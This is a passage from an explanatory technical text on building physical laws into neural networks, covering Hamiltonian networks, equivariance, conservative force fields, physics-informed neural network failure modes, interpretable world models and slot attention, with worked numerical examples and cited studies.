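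Each step therefore multiplies the energy by 1.01, and 100 steps multiply it by about 2.7, even though H is exact. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the energy still grows by about 10% over the same ten seconds.

Changing the rule slightly helps far more than shortening the steps. If the second line uses the new position, p′ = p − 0.1q′, then the quantity q² + p² + 0.1qp stays exactly constant. The energy of a mass released from rest at q = 1 then stays within about 5% of its starting value. Greydanus and colleagues used a more accurate stepping method with a very tight error tolerance. Anyone who relies on the conservation proof has to check the stepping rule as well as the network.

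### A wrong energy stays constant too

Suppose the network learns H = ½p² + 2q², the energy of a spring four times too stiff. The mass it predicts, released from rest at q = 1, follows q = cos 2t and oscillates twice as fast as the real one. The learned H stays at exactly 2, while the true energy of the predicted states, ½p² + ½q², swings between 0.5 and 2. An engineer who checked only that H stays constant would miss the error.

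Greydanus and colleagues found a similar result for three bodies attracting one another, a chaotic system. Both networks modeled the motion poorly, with about equal test errors, but the Hamiltonian network's energy error was about 2,600 times smaller.

A close fit to the data doesn't fully solve the problem, because training constrains only the slopes of H. Gruver and colleagues point out that small errors in slope can add up to a large error in H. For example, if the slope is too high by 0.01 everywhere, the error in H grows by 1 over a distance of 100.

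A learned H can also be close to the true energy and still give the wrong force. A ripple of 0.01 × sin(100q) added to the true energy is hard to see on a plot, but its slope reaches 1, as large as the spring's whole force at q = 1. Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026), in *Improving Hamiltonian Learning Through Local Energy Decomposition*, identify such fine detail as a systematic weakness of standard networks, which learn smooth variation before rapid variation.

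### Reading the parts of the energy separately

A single H mixes two things an engineer would like to see apart, the energy of motion and the energy stored in springs or gravity. Khoo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Separable Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, tried building H from two networks that meet only at the output:

H(q, p) = V(q) + T(p)

V takes only positions and returns the potential energy, and T takes only momenta and returns the kinetic energy. (The paper swaps the two letters.) If H has this form, the motion determines each part up to a constant, because dq/dt depends only on T and dp/dt only on V. An engineer can therefore plot V and compare it with a spring in the laboratory. The overstiff spring from the example above would be obvious, because its V rises by 2 between q = 0 and q = 1 instead of 0.5.

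The energy of many machines can't be split this cleanly. In a double pendulum, for instance, the kinetic energy depends on the angles as well as the momenta.

Li and colleagues let the kinetic part depend on both where necessary, and split each part into small local terms. In a chain of masses joined by springs, one shared network computes the energy of each short segment, and the total potential energy is the sum over all segments. When a segment is a single spring, the network is a function of one number, how far the spring has stretched, so it can be plotted in full on one graph.

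The researchers tested the design on six simulated systems at higher total energies than in training. They scaled the forecast error so that 1 is about as large as the natural variation in the motion. For one chain of eight masses, the standard Hamiltonian network had an error of 1.8 and the decomposed one 0.065. For a pendulum, the errors were 1.3 and 0.00000003. The pendulum result is due largely to physics that the designers supplied. They fixed the kinetic energy as proportional to p², whereas the standard network had to extrapolate that relationship.

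Li and colleagues then removed one component at a time and tested each reduced version on the chain at ordinary energies. Error rose about elevenfold without the local terms and about eightfold without the kinetic-potential split. Both versions still conserved their own H, so conservation cannot explain the difference.

The decomposition makes a correct H more likely and a wrong one easier to notice, but it doesn't guarantee a correct H. The designer also has to know which parts interact. In one test, a model limited to single springs could not represent a force between second neighbours. The researchers could compare every learned H with the true one because they had written the simulations.

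### Where the better forecasts come from

Hamiltonian networks forecast better than ordinary ones on many simple systems, and people usually credit energy conservation. Gruver and colleagues tested that explanation, separating it from other possible causes. They compared Hamiltonian networks with neural ODEs, which are ordinary networks that output rates of change, on simulated chains of pendulums and springs. The forecasts were 20 times longer than those used in training.

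- **Energy conservation.** They plotted each model's error in true energy against its forecast error. Both kinds of network fell along the same line, so a Hamiltonian network conserved the true energy no better than an ordinary network with equally good forecasts.
- **Symplectic structure.** Hamiltonian motion preserves areas in the plane of position and momentum. The researchers penalised an ordinary network for breaking this rule, and even the best penalty weight hardly improved its forecasts.
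- **Second-order structure.** They fixed dq/dt = v in an ordinary network and let it learn only the acceleration. This closed most of the gap. Hamiltonian networks without the same structure did much worse than those with it.

Most modern Hamiltonian networks get their second-order structure from splitting the energy into kinetic and potential terms, because a kinetic energy of the form ½p²/m forces dq/dt to equal p/m. This is consistent with the eightfold loss that Li and colleagues saw when they removed the split.

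Some advantage remained for systems described by joint angles, where the formula for the energy is much shorter than the formulas for the accelerations, so it is easier to learn. The advantage vanished with x and y coordinates.

A calculation in the paper shows why an accurate ordinary network conserves energy fairly well. If a model's predicted rates of change are never off by more than δ, its energy error after time T is at most T × δ × G, where G is the steepest slope of the true energy in the region the forecast passes through. For the spring, G is about 1, so an error of 0.01 in the rates can shift the energy by at most about 0.1 in ten seconds. This bound applies to any network, Hamiltonian or not.

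Some results are less favorable to structured networks. In an experiment by Greydanus and colleagues with two orbiting bodies, the Hamiltonian network kept the energy stable, but its predicted orbit drifted off course. On two of the additional systems that Gruver and colleagues tried, a plain neural ODE beat both structured designs.

The second-order version is useful for checking an agent because its design guarantees that the velocity entry is the rate of change of the position entry. Someone who reads "0.98 m/s upwards" therefore knows how the model will move the ball next. However, this version provides no proof about energy. Designers who need that proof have to keep H, though those who want only better forecasts may be better off without it.

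### Friction and contact

Real machines lose energy, and a standard Hamiltonian network cannot represent that. Add a friction force −0.1p to the spring, so that dp/dt = −q − 0.1p. Then

dH/dt = q × p + p × (−q − 0.1p) = −0.1p²

which is never positive. After ten seconds, about 37% of the energy remains. A standard Hamiltonian network would still predict 100%. Greydanus and colleagues met this problem with recordings of a real pendulum. Their network kept the energy roughly constant while the real pendulum slowly lost it, and its test loss was nearly three times that of the ordinary network. They call this a fundamental limitation.

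The standard remedy adds a separate force term to the momentum equation:

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q + F

Energy then changes only through F, at the rate (∂H/∂p) × F, so an engineer can see how much energy friction or a motor adds or removes according to the model. But a flexible F can compensate for errors in H, so H may not be the system's real energy. For example, if the true force is a spring force of −q, the network could learn H = ½p² + 2q², which gives a spring force of −4q, and F = 3q. The two forces sum to −q, so the predicted motion is right even though both H and F are wrong. Huang's symbolic law with a learned correction has the same weakness. Restricting F to −λp with λ ≥ 0 guarantees that the model's energy never rises, but F can then no longer represent a motor.

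Gruver and colleagues found that their simpler second-order network nearly matched a Hamiltonian network with such a force term on pendulums with drag, using a fraction of the parameters. They also tested the networks on simulated robots that walk and hop in MuJoCo, where the force jumps almost instantly when a foot hits the ground and the motors constantly add energy. On every robot, the second-order network did best and the Hamiltonian network did worse than the ordinary neural ODE. The Hamiltonian form, which suits a satellite much better than a walking robot, made even the training data hard to fit.

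### Equivariance

Symmetry is the other kind of law that a designer can fix in the architecture. A function f is *equivariant* to rotation if rotating its input rotates its output in the same way:

f(Rx) = R f(x) for every input x and every rotation R

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) define equivariance for any group of transformations, including shifts and reflections. An output that should not change under these transformations, such as an energy, is invariant.

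A ball on a table, tied by a spring to a post at the origin, shows how to build rotational symmetry into a network. The network's only input is the ball's distance |x| from the post, its output is a number s, and the force at position x is defined as f(x) = −s(|x|) × x. A rotation R doesn't change distances, so f(Rx) = −s(|x|) × Rx = R f(x), whatever the weights. An unconstrained network trained mostly on east-west swings might learn a spring that is weaker from north to south. With the equivariant network, a test along one compass direction covers all of them.

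Equivariance guarantees only that the predictions for different directions are consistent with one another. If s were negative, the spring would push the ball away, equally hard in every direction.

A designer can also build in a symmetry that the situation lacks. Suppose a network equivariant to every rotation in three dimensions is given one round ball at rest and predicts its acceleration. Rotating the ball about its centre leaves the input unchanged, so the predicted acceleration must also be unchanged by every rotation, which is true only if it is zero. The network therefore cannot predict that the ball falls unless its input also contains the direction of gravity, as a vector that rotates with the scene. Brehmer and colleagues treated gravity in this way.

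### Whether built-in symmetry helps large models

A network can also learn a symmetry approximately from randomly rotated copies of its training data, a method called data augmentation. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 system for predicting protein structures, used this method and dropped its predecessor's equivariant structure module. Brehmer and colleagues report that its developers, and those of a system for predicting the shapes of small molecules, found no benefit in equivariance. But AlphaFold 3 also differed from its predecessor in many other ways, so its success alone is weak evidence about the value of building symmetry into a network.

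In a more controlled comparison, Brehmer and colleagues simulated scenes of 3 to 10 rigid objects colliding under gravity. They trained two transformers, a standard one and one equivariant to shifts, rotations and reflections, to predict where every object would be a moment later. At each training budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, the equivariant model's error was about half the standard model's. At the rate the standard model improved, halving its error would take about 13 times the computation. With little data and thousands of passes through it, though, a standard model trained with augmentation did as well as the equivariant one.

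Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, but two models with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time. Their largest compute budget was about a millionth of that used by the largest language models of the time. Both models also had another prior built in, a fixed output stage that moved each object as one rigid body, so even the standard transformer did not learn physics from scratch. Early trials had shown that this stage improved accuracy substantially.

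Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of equivariant networks over unconstrained ones grows with scale. The networks predicted a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms, which chemists use to simulate how molecules move. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fitted each architecture's error to a power law, error ∝ C^(−γ), where C is the training computation. The exponent γ was 0.14 for an unconstrained network and 0.40 for the most elaborate equivariant one. Ten times the computation therefore cuts the unconstrained network's error by 28% and the equivariant network's by 60%.

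They also tried a soft constraint, penalising the unconstrained network for errors on rotated copies of each molecule. The exponent did not change, and training took six times as much compute per example.

The four architectures behind these exponents differ in more than symmetry. Within the best family, γ rose further when the network could handle finer geometric detail. Every member of that family is equivariant, so something else, such as greater expressive power, must explain the improvement. It may also explain part of the differences between families.

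*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that models without built-in rotational symmetry matched the accuracy and speed of leading equivariant models on large datasets, although they needed more passes through the data. It is therefore unsettled whether equivariance improves accuracy. Equivariance makes a model's symmetry easier to check either way, because the symmetry follows from the model's form. A model that learns the symmetry from augmented data is only approximately symmetric, so somebody has to measure how closely the symmetry holds.

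### Forces that belong to no energy

For energy conservation, however, the same 2026 work found that models predicting forces directly, instead of deriving them from an energy, often did worse in practical use even when their test accuracy was equal or better.

*The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) compares two ways for a model to predict the forces on atoms. A conservative model computes one energy and obtains every force as a slope of it. It runs two to three times slower than a model that outputs forces directly, so several recent models skip the energy. But if the forces are not slopes of any energy, atoms that move around a closed loop and return to their starting positions can gain energy on every lap.

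The ball on the table shows how little error this takes. If the true force is −x and a model adds a sideways swirl 1% as strong, always pointing anticlockwise, the model is 99% accurate on a test of individual forces. A ball circling anticlockwise at radius 1 has a total energy of 1, and the swirl adds 0.01 × 2π, or about 0.06, on the first lap. The energy doubles in about 11 laps. The swirl looks the same from every direction, so it is equivariant to rotation, and rotational symmetry does not rule it out. Reflection symmetry would rule it out, because the swirl runs clockwise in a mirror.

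Bigi and colleagues describe several ways to detect such a fault. One is to measure how the forces respond to small displacements. If forces come from an energy, nudging atom A changes the force on atom B exactly as much as nudging B changes the force on A, along matching directions. Bigi and colleagues score the asymmetry from 0, for fully conservative forces, to 1. The swirling model scores about 0.01. Another way is to simulate an isolated molecule and check whether its total energy drifts.

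In their simulations, direct forces led to unstable motion and to searches for a molecule's resting shape that had no well-defined end point. They judge these faults harder to monitor and correct than broken rotational symmetry. Augmenting the data with rotated or shifted copies can't teach conservation, because the copies don't show how the outputs change between neighbouring inputs. Their remedy is to train on direct forces first, because that is fast, and then fine-tune the model so that its forces are derived from an energy.

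Deriving forces from an energy also connects conservation to symmetry. If the energy depends only on the distance between two atoms, shifting both by the same amount does not change it, and the forces on the two atoms are equal and opposite. The total force is therefore zero, and the pair's total momentum stays constant. A model that predicts forces directly lacks this guarantee even if it is equivariant, and its users have to subtract any spurious total force afterwards.

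Gruver and colleagues found energy conservation unimportant, while Bigi and colleagues found it essential, because they asked different questions. Gruver and colleagues scored how closely forecasts of small systems followed the true path. A molecular simulation runs for so many steps that nobody expects it to follow the true path. Chemists instead want its averages, such as temperature, to be accurate, and a steady gain of energy ruins them. An agent that plans a few seconds ahead is closer to the pendulum experiments, while one that runs its world model for hours is closer to the molecular simulations.

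### Testing models for consistency without knowing the right answer

Exact physical laws hold for every molecule, so a tester can check a model against them without knowing any molecule's correct energy. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) turns this idea into fourteen tests and applies them to 64 trained models. One test rotates a cluster of atoms and checks that the forces rotate with it. Another runs a simulation forwards, reverses all the velocities to run it back, and measures how far each atom ends up from where it started. Each test converts the size d of the violation into a score exp(−d/λ), where λ is fixed for that test. A score of 1 means no violation, and a violation of size λ scores 0.37.

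Models with similar reported accuracy differed by a factor of about a hundred in the quality these tests measured. In one case, further training reduced a model's errors on reference data while its energy surface deteriorated until simulations failed, so choosing by those errors alone would have selected the worse model.

If a law is built into a model, the matching test should show only rounding error, so it mainly catches mistakes in the code. It can also reveal symmetries that the design does not guarantee. Many equivariant models build in rotations but not reflections. In a crystal with mirror symmetry, such a model can predict a sideways stress that the symmetry forbids, and over a long simulation this stress can slowly skew the crystal. Hänseroth and Dreßler's simple fix is to average the predictions for the structure and its mirror image, which doubles the computation needed to run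 the model.

The fourteen tests check whether a model is internally consistent, not whether it agrees with reference calculations. A model that predicted four times the true energy for every molecule would make every chemical bond four times too stiff. It would still be smooth, symmetric and conservative, and it could pass every test. Catching this error requires comparing the model with a measurement or a trusted calculation.

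## Physical equations and measurements as training signals

Hamiltonian networks suit systems that conserve energy, and equivariant networks suit systems with a symmetry. Many other physical laws, such as those for heat spreading through a wall or smoke drifting in a draught, are differential equations that are hard to build into an architecture. Designers usually add such an equation to the training loss as a soft constraint instead.

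### The equation in the loss

A *physics-informed neural network*, or PINN, takes a time and place as input and returns a physical quantity, such as temperature, at that time and place. *Critical Investigation of Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2022) traces the method to Dissanayake and Phan-Thien, and the name to Raissi and colleagues, who revived the method once software could differentiate networks automatically.

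Take a cup of coffee cooling in a room. Let u be the amount by which the coffee is warmer than the room, as a fraction of the starting amount, and choose the unit of time so that

du/dt = −u, with u(0) = 1

The solution is u = e^(−t), so 37% of the excess heat remains after one unit of time. A PINN's guess û(t) starts out as an arbitrary curve, and training lowers the loss

L = (û(0) − 1)² + λ × the average of (û′(t) + û(t))² over many chosen times

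The first term is the error on the starting value. The second is the average squared residual, weighted by λ. If the quantity also varies over space, another term covers the boundary conditions, such as the temperature at the two faces of a wall. Thermometer readings would add an ordinary data term, but the network can train without them because the equation supplies a target at every time the designer chooses.

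The residual is also useful after training because anyone can calculate û′ + û at new times without knowing the right answer, much as a tester can check a molecular model for consistency without reference data. A small residual can still be misleading in at least three ways.

The function u = 0 has zero residual everywhere, but it describes a cup that was never hot. Any other multiple of e^(−t) also has zero residual and describes some cooling cup, but usually one with the wrong starting temperature. The residual is therefore informative only alongside the errors on the initial and boundary conditions.

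Even with the right starting value, training can miss an error if it checks the residual at the wrong times. The curve e^(−100t) starts at exactly 1. If training checks the residual only at t = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, the largest residual is 0.0045 in magnitude. Yet at t = 0.1 the curve puts the coffee at almost exactly room temperature, when 90% of the excess heat should remain. Checking at t = 0.01 would reveal the error, because the residual there is −36.

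Some equations also amplify small errors. Suppose a chemical reaction follows du/dt = 5u(1 − u), starting from u = 0.01. A flat line at 0.01 has a squared residual of only 0.0025 at every time, so checking it at different times would not reveal a larger residual. But the true solution reaches 0.60 at t = 1 and 0.996 at t = 2.

### How training fails

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, tested PINNs on equations simple enough to solve exactly. In one of them, a wave slides round a ring without changing shape:

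∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0, with u(x, 0) = sin x

The solution is sin(x − βt), where β is the wave's speed. The other tests used a reaction of strength ρ, like the one above, and the same reaction with diffusion of strength ν. The researchers tried a range of learning rates and at least ten random starts for each case. They measured relative error, the size of the error divided by the size of the true solution, so a network that outputs zero everywhere has a relative error of 100%.

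They also tried two remedies. In curriculum training, the network first learns an easy version of the equation, such as a slow wave, then trains on a harder version, starting from the weights it has learned. In time-marching, the network learns the solution over a short stretch of time, and its prediction at the end of that stretch becomes the starting condition for the next.

| Problem | Error with ordinary training | Error with a remedy |
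|---|---|---|
| Sliding wave, β = 20 | 75% | 1.0% (curriculum) |
| Sliding wave, β = 30 | 90% | 2.0% (curriculum) |
| Sliding wave, β = 40 | 96% | 5.3% (curriculum) |
| Reaction, ρ = 5 | 98% | 7.1% (time-marching) |
| Reaction, ρ = 10 | 99.6% | 7.5% (time-marching) |
| Reaction and diffusion, ρ = 5, ν = 2 | 51% | 1.2% (time-marching) |
| Reaction and diffusion, ρ = 5, ν = 5 | 94% | 2.4% (time-marching) |

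On the reaction problem, the ordinary PINN predicted values close to zero almost everywhere. Zero satisfies the reaction equation exactly, so only the starting condition penalises that answer, which may be why the network learned it.

The remedies used the same network, so it was large enough to represent the solutions. Krishnapriyan and colleagues attribute the failures to the optimisation. When they plotted the loss around the trained weights, the surface was smooth for a slow wave and rugged for a fast one. Lowering λ smoothed the surface, but the network's output then no longer satisfied the equation.

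Differentiation causes part of the trouble because it magnifies small, rapid variations in a prediction, as it does in a learned energy. A second derivative magnifies them again, and the loss then squares the result. *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022) also found that equations with high-order derivatives amplify the noise in a network's early predictions, which corrupts the training signal.

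No remedy works equally well on every problem. Time-marching reduced the error on the sliding wave at β = 30 only from 74% to about 11%, in a run with more training points. *A Critical Review of Physics-Informed Machine Learning Applications in Subsurface Energy Systems* (2023) lists other difficulties, including sharp fronts, rapid oscillations and several interacting kinds of physics, and gives different remedies for each.

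The loss works as a check only if it is high when the network has failed. On the fast wave, Krishnapriyan and colleagues found the optimiser stuck at a high loss, so the failure was detectable. But *FP64 is All You Need* (2025) defines the failure as a residual close to zero with a solution far from the true one, so the residual can't be used to detect it. The paper also disputes the usual explanation that training falls into the wrong valley of the loss surface, arguing that the failed solution and the true one lie in the same valley and that training stops before it reaches the bottom. It proposes calculating in FP64, the 64-bit number format, to match the numerical precision of traditional equation solvers.

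### From a residual to an error bound

For the coffee cup, a short calculation turns the residual into a guarantee. Let e = û − u be the unknown error and r = û′ + û the residual. Subtracting the true equation gives

de/dt = −e + r

If r never exceeds R in size, solving this equation gives

|e(t)| ≤ |e(0)| e^(−t) + R(1 − e^(−t))

So a physics-informed neural network (PINN) with the right starting value and a residual below 0.01 at every moment has an error of at most 0.01. For the function u = 0, the residual is zero and the starting error is 1, so the error bound is e^(−t), which equals the actual error.

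The bound depends on the largest residual at any time, including times between the chosen ones. For e^(−100t) that maximum is 99, so the bound is valid but too large to be useful. The bound is good only because cooling makes errors shrink. In the reaction example, errors can grow by a factor of up to e^(5t), so the same method applied to the flat line at 0.01 gives a bound of about 218 at t = 2, for a quantity that lies between 0 and 1.

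A designer can make part of the problem, such as the initial condition, a hard constraint. If û(t) = 1 + t × N(t), where N is the network, then û(0) = 1 whatever the weights. Imposing the whole differential equation this way is much harder, and Krishnapriyan and colleagues note that hard constraints can require a lot of computation without guaranteeing better results. *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes* instead uses constrained optimisation, which treats the physics as conditions the optimiser must meet rather than as a penalty added to the loss. It reports errors several orders of magnitude lower than those of existing PINNs on its benchmarks. The network's form still permits violations, though, so this is not a hard constraint in the sense of Beucler's fixed layers.

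These difficulties persist. Carla Gomes (2026) writes in *Knowledge-Centric AI for Scientific Discovery* that models with built-in scientific knowledge can still be hard to train, do not always fully satisfy scientific laws, and often remain opaque.

### Four principles for agents that see only images

A PINN's output has a physical meaning from the start because the loss treats it as a quantity such as temperature or concentration. An agent with a camera receives pixels, which can't be substituted into the law of free fall, so an entry in its latent vector first has to represent height.

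Peper and colleagues propose four principles for bringing image-based world models closer to their definition of physical interpretability:

1. Give the latent state separate parts for separate jobs. A self-driving car's model could have one part for its own motion and surroundings, one for how other vehicles move relative to each other, and one for whatever else the picture contains.
2. Make each part respond to changes in the image as a person would expect. Dimming the scene should leave the car's position and speed unchanged but should change the part that describes appearance.
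3. Combine every kind of supervision available, strong or weak.
4. Divide the predicted picture into meaningful pieces and generate each with its own small decoder, so that a verification tool can analyse the decoders separately.

The loss for the second principle penalises the squared distance between enc(g(x)) and h(enc(x)), where g is a change to the image x, such as moving the car, and h is the change the latent state should undergo. This is a soft version of equivariance. It isn't enough by itself because when h makes no change, as when g only dims the image, an encoder that returns the same numbers for every image has zero loss. Peper and colleagues call a code that ignores meaningful changes "misaligned-invariant", and other training terms have to rule out such codes.

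The third principle covers signals that differ a great deal in how much they tell the model:

| Signal | An example with a falling ball | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact labels | The height is 8.2 m | Heights in unlabelled images |
| Intervals | The height is between 8 m and 9 m | Where in the interval the ball is |
| Smoothness | The height changes steadily between frames | Units, zero point and direction |
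| Self-supervision | Similar situations get similar codes | What any single number means |

If only some images have labels, a model trained on those can also guess labels for the rest and then train on its guesses.

The smoothness signal is an equation of motion. Peper and colleagues write it as a penalty on (p₁ − 2p₂ + p₃)², where the p's are positions in three successive frames. The bracket is zero if the object moves at constant velocity, so the penalty is the squared residual of the equation of motion with no force. For a ball in free fall filmed every 0.1 seconds, the bracket should equal −9.8 × 0.1² = −0.098. A smoothness penalty therefore pulls the ball's predicted positions slightly away from correct physics, and adding 0.098 inside the bracket would fix this.

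Peper and colleagues tested the principles on two simulated control tasks. Cart Pole involves balancing a pole on a cart and has a state of four numbers, while Lunar Lander involves landing a spacecraft and has a state of eight. The baseline model had 64 latent numbers, and training tied the first few to physical variables. The researchers then measured how far ahead each model could predict the physical state.

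Separating the state encoder from the image encoder reduced the error at longer horizons. Training on shifted images helped at every horizon on Lunar Lander but had less effect on Cart Pole. For the third principle, they labelled positions and angles but not velocities, then estimated the velocities from successive positions and used these estimates as extra labels. The extra labels also improved predictions at every horizon.

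The results for separate decoders are weaker. On Cart Pole, replacing one large decoder with three small ones cut the number of parameters by 28% and barely changed image quality. A standard similarity score, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.997 to 0.996. On Lunar Lander, the number of parameters fell by 78%, but the similarity score fell from 0.87 to 0.63. Peper and colleagues call the quality comparable, which fits only the first task. The small decoders also received the exact physical state, while the large one worked from unlabelled latent numbers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the decoder. The experiment also did not test whether a tool could verify the decoders.

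### Learning from imprecise labels

Mao and colleagues, from the same laboratory, took weak labels further. The designer supplies the form of the equations of motion but not their constants, such as the length of the pole. Instead of the true state, training uses samples from a range around it, like the rough position a GPS receiver might give. At the 10% noise level on a 5 m track, the range is 0.5 m wide and its centre can be up to 0.25 m from the true position. For each image, the model draws 50 samples from the range and moves its latent state towards their average.

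The researchers tested this on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and a simulated racing car called Donkey Car, with 60,000 recorded runs of each. In the most reliable version, one network compresses each image into codes chosen from a fixed list of 512, and a second network, trained afterwards, converts the codes into physical variables. This version's error stayed low over 30 predicted steps on Donkey Car, while the errors of ordinary sequence models grew quickly. A version with a single encoder and continuous codes was sometimes as good or better.

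However, these labels were easier to learn from than many real ones. The researchers made them by shifting the true state at random, equally often in each direction, and such errors largely cancel out over a big dataset. If a GPS receiver always read two metres too far east, a model trained on its readings would learn positions two metres too far east, and more data would not help.

Mao and colleagues also fed reconstructed images to the original controller to see whether its actions changed, and they describe the actions as largely unaffected. On Lunar Lander, the two-stage version's action accuracy was 91.5% with exact labels and 84.5% at the 10% noise level, where about one action in six was wrong.

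### What an equation can and cannot identify

A physical variable is *identifiable* if the available data and assumptions leave only one possible value for it. With a flexible encoder, world model and decoder, a latent state isn't identifiable from images alone, since any reversible transformation of it fits the images equally well. Mao and colleagues assume that a sequence of images and their other training signals together determine the variables they want. Each extra signal removes some of the ambiguity, but an equation removes less than one might expect.

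Take the mass on a spring, with mass and stiffness both 1. Suppose the designer reserves one latent entry q for the position and penalises any departure from

d²q/dt² = −q

The true position (cos t) satisfies this equation, but so do the velocity (−sin t), 3 × position, and 0.6 × position + 0.8 × velocity. A model could store any of the last three in the entry marked "position", have zero residual, and still draw every picture correctly, because a second entry can hold the missing information and the decoder can recover the true position from the two entries. An engineer who read the "position" entry as a position in metres would then be wrong.

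A few labels help a lot here. Suppose the entry is a fixed mixture a × position + b × velocity. If a label gives a position of 1 for a mass at rest at 1, a must be 1. If another gives a position of 0 for a mass moving through the centre, b must be 0. Labels that give intervals instead of exact values only narrow a and b to ranges. For the falling ball, the known strength of gravity already fixes the units, but height + 5 obeys the same law as height, so the robot needs a label to learn where the floor is.

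The constants in an equation raise the same problem. Mao and colleagues treat the cart's mass, the pole's mass and the strength of the push as separate unknowns, and they report that training recovered the simulator's true constants with low error. But doubling all three leaves every acceleration in their equations unchanged, so the motion can determine only the ratios between them. Recovering each constant separately must also depend on something else, such as the values at which training began. Mao and colleagues also warn that if the assumed equations omit an effect such as air resistance, the learned constants may partly compensate for it. The equations could then predict the motion fairly well even though the constant labelled "mass" differs from the true mass.

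*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids the ambiguity by leaving out the encoder. The network takes the physical state as input and generates the image the camera would capture. The inputs have known meanings because the researchers choose each state in a simulator and record the matching image, which gives every image an exact label.

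Geng and colleagues also changed which errors the training penalises most. They slide a white patch over each real image and measure how much the controller's action changes. Pixels that affect the action more count for more in the loss, and a second term penalises any difference between the actions the controller chooses from the real and generated images. This makes sense for testing that one controller, but the generated image may be poor in regions that have little effect on its actions, so the image is less trustworthy for a person viewing it or for a different controller.

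### Domain rules that shape a readable latent state

The scrambling argument depends on the decoder being free to undo the scrambling. Fixing what the decoder does with each latent entry removes much of that freedom. Gomes's laboratory designed deep reasoning networks this way for scientific problems with little data and a lot of established theory. An encoder produces latent entries with assigned meanings, a reasoning module penalises combinations that break the domain's rules, and a decoder uses background knowledge to reconstruct the observation. *Deep Reasoning Networks* (2019) introduced the design as a method that needs no labelled answers.

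Gomes uses the example of two overlaid handwritten Sudokus, one in digits and one in letters. For each cell, the encoder gives a probability for every symbol. The rule that a row contains each digit once is all-or-nothing, so the network uses a smooth substitute based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is.

Such a substitute can reward low entropy in each cell, so that the network settles on a single digit there. It can also average the probabilities over the nine cells of a row and reward high entropy in that average, so that all nine digits appear equally often. A row of nine confident 4s meets only the first condition, while a row in which every cell is equally undecided among the nine digits meets only the second. Only a row with each digit exactly once fully satisfies both.

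The rules don't determine which digit is which, however, because swapping every 3 with every 7 turns a valid Sudoku into another valid one. The decoder resolves this ambiguity by using a stored example of each digit to draw it, so a network that swapped 3 and 7 would draw the wrong picture.

The scientific version concerns crystals. When X-rays pass through a powdered sample, they come out strongly at certain angles, and each kind of crystal has its own pattern of peaks. A sample often mixes several kinds in unknown proportions, and the task is to separate them. The latent state contains the probability of each crystal type and the spacing of its atoms. The decoder computes the peaks from Bragg's law,

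wavelength = 2 × spacing × sin θ

where θ is half the angle by which the X-rays turn. With a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms and a spacing of 3.00, the X-rays turn by about 29.7 degrees. If foreign atoms stretch the crystal by 1%, the peak moves to about 29.4 degrees. The entry for spacing can't secretly hold something else, because Bragg's law would put the peaks in the wrong place. A chemist can also compare the spacing with published values for that crystal.

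Gomes reports that the method identified the crystals in a mixture of bismuth, copper and vanadium oxides, which human experts had been unable to do. It revealed a combination of three crystal types that responded to light better than a leading single-crystal material, although researchers had assumed that such mixtures perform worse. This is her own laboratory's account, but the result can be checked beyond its reconstruction error, because the method identified specific crystals whose properties other researchers can measure.

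The approach needs a reliable theory of how the hidden quantities produce the data, which exists for X-ray diffraction but not for camera images of a cluttered kitchen. A fixed decoder also cannot separate quantities that have the same effect on the observation, just as the cart's motion cannot separate mass from force. Gomes's group has applied the design to soil carbon, using a climate model as the decoder and more than twenty latent quantities for the processes involved. Each quantity has a scientific name, but if two of them could change together without changing the predicted carbon, the data would not determine either value.

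## Objects as the units of a learned model

A decoder built on Bragg's law works because a chemist can list the hidden quantities in advance. A kitchen table may hold three objects now and five a minute later, so a fixed list of quantities can't describe it. A designer can instead divide the latent state into *slots*, each reserved for one object, and apply the same rules of motion to every slot. This builds in the assumption that the world consists of objects without specifying which ones. The system still has to divide the image into objects, describe them and predict how they affect one another.

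### From pixels to slots

*QASA* (2026) describes slot attention as the mainstream way to find objects in images without labels. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues introduced it in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). *Improving Object-centric Learning with Query Optimization* (2022) sets out the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An image network turns the picture into a list of feature vectors, one for each small patch.
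2. The method creates a few slots and fills them with random numbers.
3. Learned linear maps turn each patch n into a key kₙ and a value vₙ, and each slot s into a query q_s.
4. The network divides each patch among the slots. Slot s receives the share

   A(n, s) = exp(kₙ · q_s / √D) / Σᵣ exp(kₙ · qᵣ / √D)

   where D is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all slots.
5. Each slot takes the average of the patches' values, weighted by its shares.
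6. A small network combines this average with the slot's old contents. The new contents give a new query, and steps 4 to 6 repeat a few times.
7. A decoder turns the final slots back into a picture, and training penalises the difference from the original.

The shares for a patch add up to 1, so a slot can increase its share only if other slots' shares fall. Suppose a picture has two patches of a red ball, each with key (3, 0), and two patches of a blue cup, each with key (0, 3). Slot A starts with the query (1, 0.5) and slot B with (0.5, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, this example omits the √D, uses the keys as values, and makes each slot's average its next query.

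A ball patch scores 3 with slot A and 1.5 with slot B, so A gets 82% of it and, by the same calculation, 18% of each cup patch. Slot A's average is therefore (2.45, 0.55), and in the next round A gets 99.7% of each ball patch. The slots start with random numbers partly because two slots that started with the same numbers would stay identical.

A person can check the division by colouring each patch according to the slot with the largest share of it. The colours are necessary because slots are, as Locatello and colleagues put it, exchangeable. Any slot can take any object, so the ball may be in slot A in one picture and slot B in the next.

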